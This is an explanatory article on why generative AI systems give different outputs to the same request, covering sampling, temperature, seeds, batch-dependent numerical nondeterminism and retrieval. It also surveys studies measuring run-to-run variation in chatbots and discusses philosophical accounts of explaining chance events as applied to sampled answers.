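# What transparency and explanation can tell users about the stochastic behaviour of generative AI

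## Why the same request can produce different outputs

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, pictures, computer code or other material in response to a request, usually called a prompt. Chatbots, the best-known kind, often word their answers differently when they receive the same question twice, and sometimes the two answers disagree. The answers vary because the system assigns probabilities to a vast number of possible outputs for each request, and each run (one complete generation from a request) produces one of them. The possible outputs and their probabilities make up the output distribution.

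Anyone who asks why a generative AI system produced a particular output soon finds that the same request can produce different ones. Transparency means giving users true and usable information about a system, including its settings, its version and how often it fails. An explanation answers a why-question about one output or a pattern of outputs. What either can offer depends on where the variation comes from. Engineers deliberately introduce some of it by building in randomness. The rest comes from the system's arithmetic and the product built around the model.

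### From scores to a token

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It picks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model boils the text so far down to a list of numbers, compares that list with a stored list for every token in the vocabulary, and gives each token a score: the closer the match, the higher the score. Engineers call these scores logits. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For a token *i* with score zᵢ, the probability is

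pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and there are only three possible next tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, the formula doubles every score before taking exponentials, which makes the top token even more likely.

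| Token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| sofa | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| roof | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(Two of the columns sum to 1.01 because of rounding.) Temperature never changes which token leads, only by how much.

The model produces only these probabilities, and a separate procedure uses them to pick one token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore warns against the common description of a model as predicting the "next best word". Picking a token at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. Aboulalaâ illustrates this with a dart landing at random on a line of length 1, divided into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. In the example at temperature 1, "mat" covers 0 to 0.67, "sofa" covers 0.67 to 0.91, and "roof" covers the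 rest, so a dart at 0.80 gives "sofa". At temperature 0.5, the piece for "mat" reaches 0.87, so the same dart gives "mat".

Chat systems commonly exclude unlikely tokens before choosing one at random. The usual method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. With p at 0.9, "mat" and "sofa" stay because their probabilities add up to 0.91, and they are rescaled to 0.73 and 0.27. "Roof" can no longer be chosen. This guards against the many tokens that are each very improbable but whose probabilities add up. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3 per cent of the probability at every step, an answer of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on that error.

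Software can pick the most likely token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding, but the resulting text tends to be flat and to fall into loops. Sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability, avoids that but makes exact repetition rare. Even if the most likely token had a two-in-three chance of being picked at every step, it would be picked at all 20 steps of a 20-token output only about once in 3,300 runs.

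The random draw that selects each token is not truly random. A deterministic program called a pseudo-random number generator produces a sequence of numbers that behave like random ones, and a starting number called the seed fixes the whole sequence. Two copies of a model with the same prompt, settings and seed therefore draw the same first token, which gives them the same text to continue, and so on to the end. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that a stochastic process can still be repeatable. Their argument requires both copies to compute exactly the same scores, which often does not happen in practice.

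### How one token changes the rest

Each token a model draws becomes part of the text, and the scores of all later tokens depend on it. Most draws affect only the wording, but some change the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls these forking tokens. For example, "Billy woke up in a" leads to a different story if the next word is "hotel" than if it is "spaceship". Similarly, a model asked for the British head of state names Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. To look for forks in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, the researchers went through finished answers token by token, swapped in each likely alternative and generated 30 continuations from each. They found forks at names and dates, as one would expect, but also at tokens as minor as an opening bracket.

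An early token can affect what a model writes much later, even when the text in between stays the same. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning that opened with "Okay" or "Alright" ran much longer than reasoning that opened with "First" or "To". To test whether this was only because different openings lead to different early sentences, the paper took the first 200 tokens of existing reasoning on school mathematics problems, changed only the first token, and let the model continue. In the smallest of its three models, replacing a long-running opener with "To" cut the average remaining length from 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 86.3 per cent, so the edit had not simply broken the reasoning. The opposite swap lengthened the text, though in one of the larger models only slightly.

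Image generators involve chance from the start. Many are diffusion models, which are trained by adding random noise to pictures until only noise remains, then learning to remove it a little at a time. To make a new picture, as Aboulalaâ explains, the program starts with pure noise, like the static on an old television, and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The seed determines the starting noise, so for a given model and settings, the same prompt and seed produce the same picture, while a new seed produces a different one. According to *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the starting noise strongly affects colours, poses and layout whatever the prompt, so a lion and a cat made from the same seed often share a composition. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) cites evidence that the same prompt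 can give consistently good or poor results depending on the seed alone.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software normally skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score. Even without this randomness, the same prompt often doesn't give the same text every time, because of rounding.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it writes, and changing the order can alter the last digits of its scores.

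*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the changes in the order of addition to the number of other requests the server is handling. Servers process requests in batches, and the software chooses how to split up the sums according to the size of the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the same request is grouped with different requests on different runs. A busy server and a quiet one therefore add in different orders, and users cannot predict how busy the server will be. The Thinking Machines paper also shows that a common explanation is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, the order varies because graphics processors do many sums at once and different parts of the chip may finish first. However, repeating the same multiplication on the same processor a thousand times gives exactly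 the same digits each time.

He's team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then split at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those two answers don't conflict, since Queens is part of New York City, but the count of distinct texts doesn't show how many of the 80 disagreed on a fact. When the team replaced the addition routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts matched, which is strong evidence that the dependence on batch size caused the variation.

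The repair slows the software down. In a separate test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to adopt such routines. They work only while the model, the software and the type of processor stay the same, and *DiFR* (2025) stresses this limit because real services often mix all three. *DiFR* also describes another way that strangers' requests can affect an output. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks can depend on what else is in the batch.

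A change of this kind is rare for any single token. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's top choice at 32,640 points when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice flipped at 62 points, and each time the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart. Nothing flipped with 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits than the usual 16-bit ones but need about twice the memory and computation. The rare flips add up over a whole text. In their test on school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of generated answers differed in at least one token between the two conditions, and training the model to keep its leading scores further apart reduced that only to 38.1 per cent. They caution against calling the disturbance random, because the arithmetic repeats exactly for a given batch shape. A request therefore follows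 one of a few fixed paths, but the user cannot choose which.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examines token probabilities instead of finished text. Across 50 runs per setting, on four models and four types of processor, numerical noise changed probabilities most when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, and almost not at all when they were close to 0 or 1. The noise in the tokens' scores is similar across the whole range, but softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, shrinks its effect near 0 and 1. With two candidate tokens, a shift of 0.1 in the gap between their scores moves a probability of 0.50 to about 0.525, but moves one of 0.990 only to 0.991.

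Fu and colleagues conclude that the noise also affects text generated at ordinary temperatures, where it changes the probabilities used to select each token. This is a real obstacle to replaying a run from its seed, because the same random number can now select a different token if it falls near the boundary between two. The noise probably matters little for the range of answers an ordinary user sees. Only about 1 per cent of the probabilities that Fu and colleagues tracked varied by as much as 0.05, and drawing a new random number for every token has a far larger effect.

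### What else changes between runs

A chatbot contains more than a model, and the other parts vary too. Many products search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the prompt. If the search returns a different page, the model receives a different prompt, even though the user typed the same words. Stored notes from earlier conversations can also change the prompt. The provider may route the request to another server or another version of the model, or may have updated the model since the last request. All of this counts as nondeterminism in the broad sense, which covers any difference between runs with the same request and settings, whatever its cause.

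Differences between runs have more serious consequences with agents, systems in which a model can use tools such as databases and payment systems. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-service agent handling a refund dispute. One run looks up the order, while another, whose command differs by a few tokens, passes the case to a human. The two runs then receive different information and diverge further. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this if the order database has changed between runs.

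A user who gets a different answer to the same request cannot tell from the output whether random sampling or a model update caused the change. Repeating the request several times in a row shows roughly how much the answers vary, and researchers have measured this variation in consumer products. To distinguish random variation from an update, the user also needs to know the model version and settings, which not every product shows.

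### Three things a user might want explained

Bigelow and colleagues report a case in which GPT-3.5 worked through a multiple-choice physics problem. Its equation came to 8.9 metres per second squared, which was the correct option, but it then gave the answer as 9.8. At the first digit of that answer, 9 had a probability of 54 per cent and 8 had a probability of 29 per cent.

A user may want to know why the model wrote 9.8 in a particular output. A good explanation would name whatever raised the score of the 9. Perhaps it was the familiar figure for gravity at the Earth's surface, which is also 9.8, though that is a guess. But a run with sampling could have written 8 instead of 9 from the same scores, and then only the draw would separate the right answer from the wrong one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a starker example. A user tells a model to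 choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE", and later asks which number it was. If the temperature is zero until that last question and above zero for the reply, every game is in the same state when the question arrives, yet one may end in 7 and another in 3. A secret choice can't explain the difference, because the games first differ at the final draw.

The *output distribution* describes which outputs the system might produce and how often. For that digit, it includes the 54 and 29 per cent probabilities. A single output does not reveal these figures, and Shkolnikov warns against treating a sampled answer as evidence that the model scored it highest, since sampling sometimes selects a less likely answer. Learning the distribution requires either the probabilities themselves or many runs. Explaining it means finding what in the prompt or the training makes 9 likelier than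 8, which does not depend on the random draw.

The user may instead care about the system's *record of failure*, meaning how often it gets questions like this one wrong. The output distribution does not contain this information, because the probability of the output 9.8 does not indicate whether 9.8 is true. A system could give the same wrong answer in all of a thousand runs. Measuring the failure rate requires many requests whose right answers are already known, and a note of the version and settings, since an update can make the figures out of date. For agents whose behaviour varies, Hydari and Iqbal recommend this sort of evidence, such as success rates and how runs fail, because a single run is often not enough to judge by.

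## How much answers vary from run to run

Researchers measure how much a system's answers vary by sending it the same request many times and comparing the results. Two answers can differ in wording, in content (the items or facts they contain) or in conclusion (the verdict or first choice). They can differ at one level and agree at another, so the variation researchers find depends on which level they compare.

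### Wording, content and conclusion

Suppose a pet owner asks a chatbot twice to recommend a robot vacuum cleaner. Both answers have the same content, a description of the same five machines, but they differ in wording and conclusion. One puts machine A first, and the other puts machine B first.

Answers that differ by only a few words can also give contradictory advice. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a working assistant that searches product documentation before it answers. When asked about a kind of workspace called a sandbox, it wrote in one run that production sandboxes "cannot be reset" and in another that they "can be reset, with caution".

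Gupta and colleagues asked the assistant 739 questions ten times each and compared every pair of answers to the same question. The pairs averaged 0.49 out of 1 for shared word sequences and 0.90 for similarity of meaning, so the researchers conclude that the meaning stays much the same while the wording changes. But a language model used as a judge classed 8,092 pairs, about a quarter, as not conveying the same answer. Automatic scores for meaning can rate two sentences as close even when one has "can" and the other has "cannot", so a high average doesn't rule out contradictions.

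An average over many questions can also hide changes in the answers to individual questions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times. Each answer was a single letter, so only the conclusion could vary. At a temperature of 0.3, the small model Llama-3-8B got almost the same total score every time, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Yet it chose the same letter at least nine times out of ten on only 53 per cent of the questions. At a temperature of 1, that fell to 11 per cent. Three larger models were this consistent on 87 to 98 per cent of questions even at temperature 1. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

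### Sixty thousand answer lists

In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) ran the largest test of consumer chatbots. They used 200 questions that call for a list, divided equally among facts, health, science, local matters and products. They took 150 from two existing collections of prompts and wrote the other 50. They put each question to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States, using the public websites without logging in. This produced 60,000 responses in 1,200 sets of 50, all from 11 to 14 July 2026. A typical set took between three and seven minutes, which left little time for news or software updates to affect the answers. A language model then extracted the listed items in order. Two people checked 180 of these lists and found no mistakes in the first items.

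Fewer than one pair of answers in a thousand matched word for word. Two lists from the same set had, on average, 60 per cent of their combined items in common, and they named a different first item 32 per cent of the time. The first item is the closest thing a list has to a conclusion, although the engine isn't necessarily recommending it over the others.

The first item varies partly independently of the rest of the list. All 50 runs began with the same item in 315 of the 1,200 sets, but they all returned the same list in only 65. When two runs began with different items, both lists contained both items 41 per cent of the time, so a user who reads the whole list will often find the other run's first item further down.

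Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that the company SparkToro found ChatGPT and Google's AI search returned the same list of brands less than 1 per cent of the time. This test counts two lists as different if a single brand changes, so the variation looks larger than it would under a looser test.

Stability depended mostly on the question. Differences between questions accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in how well the lists in a set agreed, compared with 3 per cent for topic and about 1 per cent for the choice of chatbot. Grouping by question would account for about 17 per cent by chance. It was hard to tell in advance which questions would get stable answers, because everything the researchers recorded about a question, including its topic and language, explained only about a fifth of the differences. The one clear pattern was that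 objective questions got more stable lists than subjective ones. The questions the researchers wrote also got more stable lists than those from existing collections, so tests with purpose-written questions may make chatbots look steadier than they are in ordinary use. The figure of 32 per cent is an average over these 200 questions and can't be assumed to hold for any particular one.

### How many runs it takes to find the leading answer

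If the first item changes from run to run, a user might ask several times and take the one that comes first most often. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) recommends at least seven runs a day to estimate how often a chatbot mentions a brand, and eight to estimate how often it cites a source. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested whether such numbers are also enough to find the leader, the item that came first most often in a set of 50 runs. In seven sets out of ten, the leader was at least 40 percentage points ahead of the runner-up, and eight runs almost always found it. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs found the leader 51 per cent of the time, and 25 runs only 60 per cent. Only 88 of the 1,033 sets had a lead this small.

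A simplified case shows why extra runs help so little. Suppose only two items ever come first, and the user picks whichever wins more runs. (An odd number of runs avoids ties.)

| How often each item comes first | Chance that 9 runs find the leader | Chance that 25 runs find the leader | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 90% | 98% | about 15 |
| 60% and 40% | 73% | 85% | about 65 |
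| 55% and 45% | 62% | 69% | about 270 |
| 53% and 47% | 57% | 62% | about 750 |

When two items are almost equally common, halving the gap between their frequencies roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to tell which is more common. Finding the most common item is harder still in real lists, because a third or fourth item can also appear most often in a small sample.

No fixed number of runs suits every question. *From Stochastic to Stable* (Sielinski, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for a related task, ranking the websites that AI search tools cite. Under this rule, researchers collect data until the ranking is stable and the differences between the sites' shares are larger than the uncertainty in them. When results are close, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recommend reporting how often each item came first instead of naming a winner. This tells the user more, since an item that leads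 by 53 to 47 is not one the chatbot consistently puts first.

### Judgments over thirty days

Chatbots' policy judgments varied much less from run to run than their lists did. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots to score 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 imagined reforms from 1 to 5. The test covered Mistral's chatbot, Google's Gemini Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, with Opus 5 tested at two effort settings. It ran twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, with the two runs back to back and each in a fresh chat.

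When a chatbot scored the same action twice on the same day, the two scores differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude models and Gemini, and 0.55 for Mistral. One score was positive (beneficial) and the other negative (harmful) in less than 1 per cent of cases for the Claude models, 2.3 per cent for Mistral and almost 4 per cent for Gemini. Scores for some actions were much less consistent than these averages. Across all the chatbots and days, expanded parole and asylum admissions got a positive score in 54 per cent of responses, a negative one in 29 per cent and zero in the rest.

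Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev shuffled the items each day but kept the same order for both runs within a day, and thinks the new order caused most of the jump. If so, the same-day figures leave out variation that users would encounter, because they seldom phrase and arrange a request identically. News is an unlikely cause, since the actions were months or years old. After the first day, the scores drifted slowly, by another 0.06 to 0.14 points over 24 days for every chatbot except Mistral's.

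Mistral's scores abruptly became milder on 27 September, when the company moved the account to a new version of its service. The comments also became three to four times longer, and confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. Mistral's release notes had described the move, but the chat window showed it mainly as a renamed option.

Anthropic's models changed with even less warning. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, wrote longer comments and rated the reforms less effective. Claude Opus 5 was noticeably more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out, then returned to normal on the release day. Vasilyev found no documented cause for these changes.

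*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) surveyed 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. According to Vasilyev, it found both gradual drift and sudden shifts in their answers, only some of which coincided with known updates.

### When the system chooses the categories

Businesses use language models to sort large numbers of customer comments into themes such as "slow delivery", and then count how many comments fall under each. If the themes change from run to run, the counts can't show whether complaints are rising. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measured this with what they call theme churn. For two runs that return K₁ and K₂ themes, of which M match in meaning,

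theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

If two runs each return five themes and three of them match, the churn is 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. A churn of 0 means all the themes match, and 1 means none do.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and asked three questions about them, ten times each. When the model read all the comments and formed its own themes, churn averaged 0.765, which means that two lists of five themes would have little more than one theme in common. Splitting the comments among ten parallel calls and merging the results did not reduce churn, which was 0.841. The third system used a stored taxonomy, a fixed set of themes with each comment already labelled, and its churn was 0.104. Whenever a theme appeared in two of this system's runs, its count was the same in both.

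The figures depend on how similar two theme names must be to count as a match. In a related test with another model, Claude Fable 5, a looser rule gave a churn of 0.44 and a stricter one 0.81. The system with the taxonomy was far more stable under every rule. Part of this stability comes from doing the sorting only once, in advance, and Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back at that stage.

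This result suggests why Vasilyev found stable judgments where Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found unstable lists. Vasilyev's prompt supplied the items and the scale, so a chatbot only had to place each item. An open list also depends on which items the chatbot includes, how many it gives and which it puts first. The measures differ too, because a score can move from +3 to +2 without changing sign, while a tiny shift can swap two closely matched items at the top of a list. Nobody in these studies asked the same question in both forms, so this explanation is an inference. Open lists can also be perfectly stable when the model strongly favours certain items, as happened with some of the 200 questions.

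### What an outsider can trace to sampling

When an assistant searches before it answers, its answers can vary because the search finds different sources or because the assistant writes about the same sources differently. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, tried to separate these two causes in Reddit Answers, a tool that searches the discussion site Reddit and summarises what it finds. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each, about five hours apart, and recorded which posts each answer drew on. Exactly the same posts were used in 41.8 per cent of pairs of runs for questions from large communities and 24.6 per cent for questions from small ones.

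When the posts matched, the text was nearly identical in 89.6 per cent of pairs for large communities and 74.8 per cent for small ones. When the posts differed, that almost never happened. Goyal and colleagues conclude that nearly all the variation comes from retrieval, the step that selects the posts. Their evidence is strong, but if the service sometimes returned a saved answer, both the posts and the text would match for that reason alone. They assume that each request gets a fresh answer, which is hard to confirm from outside.

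Retrieval isn't the main source of variation in every system. In the *Ask Again* data, ChatGPT runs that reported the same search query and cited the same websites produced more similar lists than other runs, but the lists still differed. Gupta and colleagues could trace the steps inside their documentation assistant to find the first one where two runs differed. Among pairs with different answers, that step was the search in 43.9 per cent of cases, often because one run had sent out more searches at once than the other. In 18 per cent, including the contradiction about sandboxes, the searches were the same and only the final text differed. These shares show where runs first diverged, but the first difference may not be what changed the answer.

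Differences in retrieval can result from sampling. In an assistant like this one, the model writes its own search queries token by token, so a random draw can change the query, which changes the pages found and then the answer. Someone who sees only the answer and its sources would blame the search engine, although the variation began with sampling. Rounding differences on a busy server could change the query in the same way.

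An outsider can, however, separate variation between runs from change over time. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) proves that this takes at least two runs on each occasion. Suppose someone asks a question once a day, and a certain website appears among the sources on 40 per cent of days. The site may have a 40 per cent chance of appearing in any run, or the service may change its pool of sources daily and include the site in every run on the days when it is in the pool. One run a day cannot distinguish these cases, however long it continues, but a second run straight after the first can. If the site appeared in the first run, it will appear in the second 40 per cent of the time if each run is left to chance, and every time if the daily pool determines the sources.

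When Mehri and colleagues tested ChatGPT this way, the sites it cited overlapped by 30 per cent between runs on the same occasion and by 28 per cent between days. Nearly all the apparent daily change was therefore variation between runs. The researchers run a company that sells such measurements, so they have an interest in showing that more are needed, but Schulte and colleagues found much the same across four services.

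### What asking twice reveals

If a chatbot reaches different conclusions in two runs of the same question, it has no fixed answer to that question. Two matching conclusions are only weak evidence that its answer is fixed. An answer with probability p in each run will appear in all of k independent runs with probability pᵏ. Even an answer with a probability of only 22 per cent would appear in both of two runs about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. By the usual 95 per cent standard, two matching runs therefore rule out only probabilities below about 22 per cent, while ten rule out those below about 74 per cent.

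Mehri and colleagues use the same arithmetic to calculate that a source missing from three runs could still have a 63 per cent chance of appearing in the next.

Repeating a request in a new chat gives a more independent second answer, because in the same chat the first answer becomes part of the prompt. Memory of earlier conversations can still make two chats less independent than they look.

A stable answer can still be wrong, and most of these studies did not check whether the answers were true. In one of its questions, *Ask Again* asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their answers. Perplexity gave the same three sports in all 100 of its answers, and Kambala was not one of them. A user who repeatedly asked only one of these chatbots would not have learned that another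 answered differently.

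## Whether an output drawn by chance can be explained

Suppose a user describes a job offer to a chatbot, with a good salary and a long commute, and asks whether to take it. Over many runs of that prompt, 70 per cent produce "yes" and 30 per cent produce "no". The user runs it once, gets "no" and asks why. The long commute is an obvious reason to give, but it was also in the prompt in every run that produced "yes".

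Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s over whether a chance event can be explained. They wrote about decaying atoms, diseases and balls drawn from urns, but their arguments also apply to a sampled answer. How far such an answer can be explained depends largely on whether the user asks "why did it say no?" or "why did it say no rather than yes?"

### Explaining an unlikely answer

The debate starts with Carl Hempel's account of explanation, which structured nearly all later discussion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. Hempel held that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected, so the facts and laws that explain a chance event must make it highly probable. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, describes Hempel's standard as "practical certainty". Sober, in *Contrastive Causal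 Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, puts it at a probability above one half. On Sober's looser reading, only the model's "yes" has an explanation, not its "no".

Railton imagines a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black. Hempel's rule lets us explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, although the same kind of spin produces both. It also doesn't let us explain why the wheel stopped at any particular red stop, since each has only a 1 per cent chance, even though the wheel must stop at one of them to land on red. Any exact wording of a long answer from a language model is also improbable, even when each of its tokens was likely, so Hempel's rule would leave the wording of even the most ordinary long answer unexplained.

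Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, replied that what we understand in such cases is the process, and that the explanation is "the same no matter what the outcome". He made an exception for outcomes so probable that we can treat them as certain, where he accepted Hempel's account. Railton sees no reason for the exception, because if the process is what explains an outcome, that holds whether the outcome was likely or unlikely.

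In Railton's own account, the explainer derives the event's chance from a law and the facts of the case, then adds that the event happened. For the chatbot, the trained model and the sampling formula serve as the law, and the prompt supplies the facts. Together they imply that "no" had a 30 per cent chance, and the explainer adds that "no" came up. An explanation of "yes" would start from the same law and facts.

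Railton also requires an explanation to describe the mechanism. A falling barometer lets us predict bad weather but doesn't explain it. Falling air pressure is a better explanation, but still a poor one until someone describes how it changes the weather. By this standard, 300 "no" answers in 1,000 runs let a user estimate the chance of a "no" on the next run, but they don't explain the answer. An explanation would have to describe how the prompt raises the score of "no".

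Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, also rejected the idea that an explanation must show the event was to be expected. His alternative was statistical relevance: a factor F helps to explain an event E, in circumstances C, if

P(E | C and F) ≠ P(E | C)

The vertical bar means "given". In a well-known example of Salmon's, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The outcome was certain, but the pills don't explain it, because it was just as certain without them. High probability is therefore not enough for an explanation, and the case of the wheel suggests it isn't necessary either.

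Suppose the model says "no" in 30 per cent of runs when the prompt mentions the commute, but in only 10 per cent when it doesn't. The commute is relevant because it triples the chance of a "no", even though "no" remains the less likely answer. If removing a polite greeting leaves the chance at 30 per cent, the greeting is irrelevant. Anyone who can run the model many times can check such claims, and researchers have built methods that search a prompt for the words that affect the answer.

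### Why "no" rather than "yes"

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis thought that we can explain a chance event but can never explain why it happened rather than the alternative. He illustrates what the second kind of explanation requires by considering why he went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford or Uppsala. "Because Monash University invited me" is a good answer, since that invitation would not have led him to Oxford. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains is a bad answer, because it would have been among the causes wherever he had gone.

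Applied to the chatbot, the argument runs as follows.

1. To explain why one outcome happened rather than another, we must cite something in its causal history that would not have been in the history of the other outcome, had that happened instead.
2. When a chance process can produce either of two outcomes from the same state, everything that leads up to the draw is the same for both.
3. The model's "yes" and "no" are two such outcomes, since the prompt, the model and the probabilities are the same in every run.
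4. So nothing explains why the model said "no" rather than "yes".

Like the trains, the commute was among the causes of the "no" but would also have been among the causes of a "yes". For the same reason, nothing explains why a run produced "yes" rather than "no", although "yes" was more likely. Lewis still thinks that a user who asks only "why did it say no?" can get a real answer, because even a chance event has causes. *The Explanation of Chance Events* finds this division less satisfactory and argues that a chance event can have a real explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason.

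Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls Lewis's kind of position an untenable compromise. If we can explain chance events at all, he argues, we can also explain why one happened rather than another. Sober sets out the test that Hitchcock proposes. A factor X is relevant to why E happened rather than A if

P(E | X and (E or A)) ≠ P(E | E or A)

with background facts assumed on both sides. In words, we take for granted that one of the two outcomes happened, and ask whether X changes the odds between them. The commute passes, because it makes "no" more likely. This amounts to rejecting premise 1, since the factor may be in the history of both outcomes as long as it shifts the balance.

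Sober objects that the test treats the two outcomes alike. The commute lowers the probability of "yes" from 90 to 70 per cent, so by that test it is equally relevant to why a run produced "yes" rather than "no". Yet it would be strange to tell a user who got "yes" that the long commute explains it. Sober's own rule is that a cause explains why one outcome happened rather than another only if it makes the first more probable than the second. A coin's bias towards heads can therefore explain why it landed heads rather than tails, but even odds or a bias towards tails can't.

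These rules give different verdicts on the 70/30 model:

| What the rule requires | Question | A run that says "yes" | A run that says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer had a probability above one half | Why this answer? | Explained | Not explained |
| A known process gave the answer some chance | Why this answer? | Explained | Explained |
| The two answers had different histories | Why this rather than the other? | Not explained | Not explained |
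| Some factor changed the odds | Why this rather than the other? | Explained | Explained |
| The answer was the likelier of the two | Why this rather than the other? | Explained | Not explained |

Sober's rule sets the cutoff at equal odds, so a prompt can explain a "yes" that it made 51 per cent likely but not one that it made 49 per cent likely. He softens this by suggesting that the difference between the two probabilities measures how well the cause explains the contrast. The difference is 0.40 when "yes" is favoured 70/30, 0.02 at 51/49, and 1 when the outcome is certain.

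Lewis and Hitchcock disagree largely over what the user wants to know. A user who hears that the commute tripled the chance of "no" has learned what changed the odds, which is what Hitchcock's test is meant to identify. The same user may still ask why this run ended in "no" when most runs of the same prompt did not, and no fact about the prompt can answer that. An accurate reply would be that the commute raised the chance of "no" from 10 to 30 per cent, and the rest was luck. Lewis could accept this reply as an answer to the plain question of why the run ended in "no".

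Some questions with "rather than" have good answers even on Lewis's terms. Sober describes an urn in which 20 per cent of the balls are green and the rest red. The mix of balls explains why someone drew green rather than purple, since the urn holds no purple balls, but not why they drew green rather than red. Similarly, if a chatbot sometimes recommends vacuum cleaner A and sometimes B but never F, whatever keeps F's probability near zero explains why it named A rather than F.

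A user can also compare two people's results. Lipton discusses why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late effect of syphilis. Only Smith had untreated syphilis, which answers the question even though most people with the disease never develop paresis. Suppose a colleague asks about the same job without mentioning a commute and gets "yes". Only the first user's answer has the commute in its history, so it counts as an explanation under Lewis's rule. The difference still depends largely on chance. The probability that the first user gets "no" and the colleague gets "yes" is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 per cent. If neither prompt had mentioned the commute, the probability would have been 9 per cent.

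### Replaying the seed

Premise 2 depends on the draw being a matter of chance, but computers use pseudo-random numbers, which a seed fixes in advance. Suppose the generator produced 0.83, and the software gives "yes" for numbers below 0.70 and "no" for the rest. The history of the "no" then includes a number above 0.70, which the history of a "yes" could not. Lewis's argument therefore no longer applies, and we can answer that the model produced "no" rather than "yes" because the number was 0.83.

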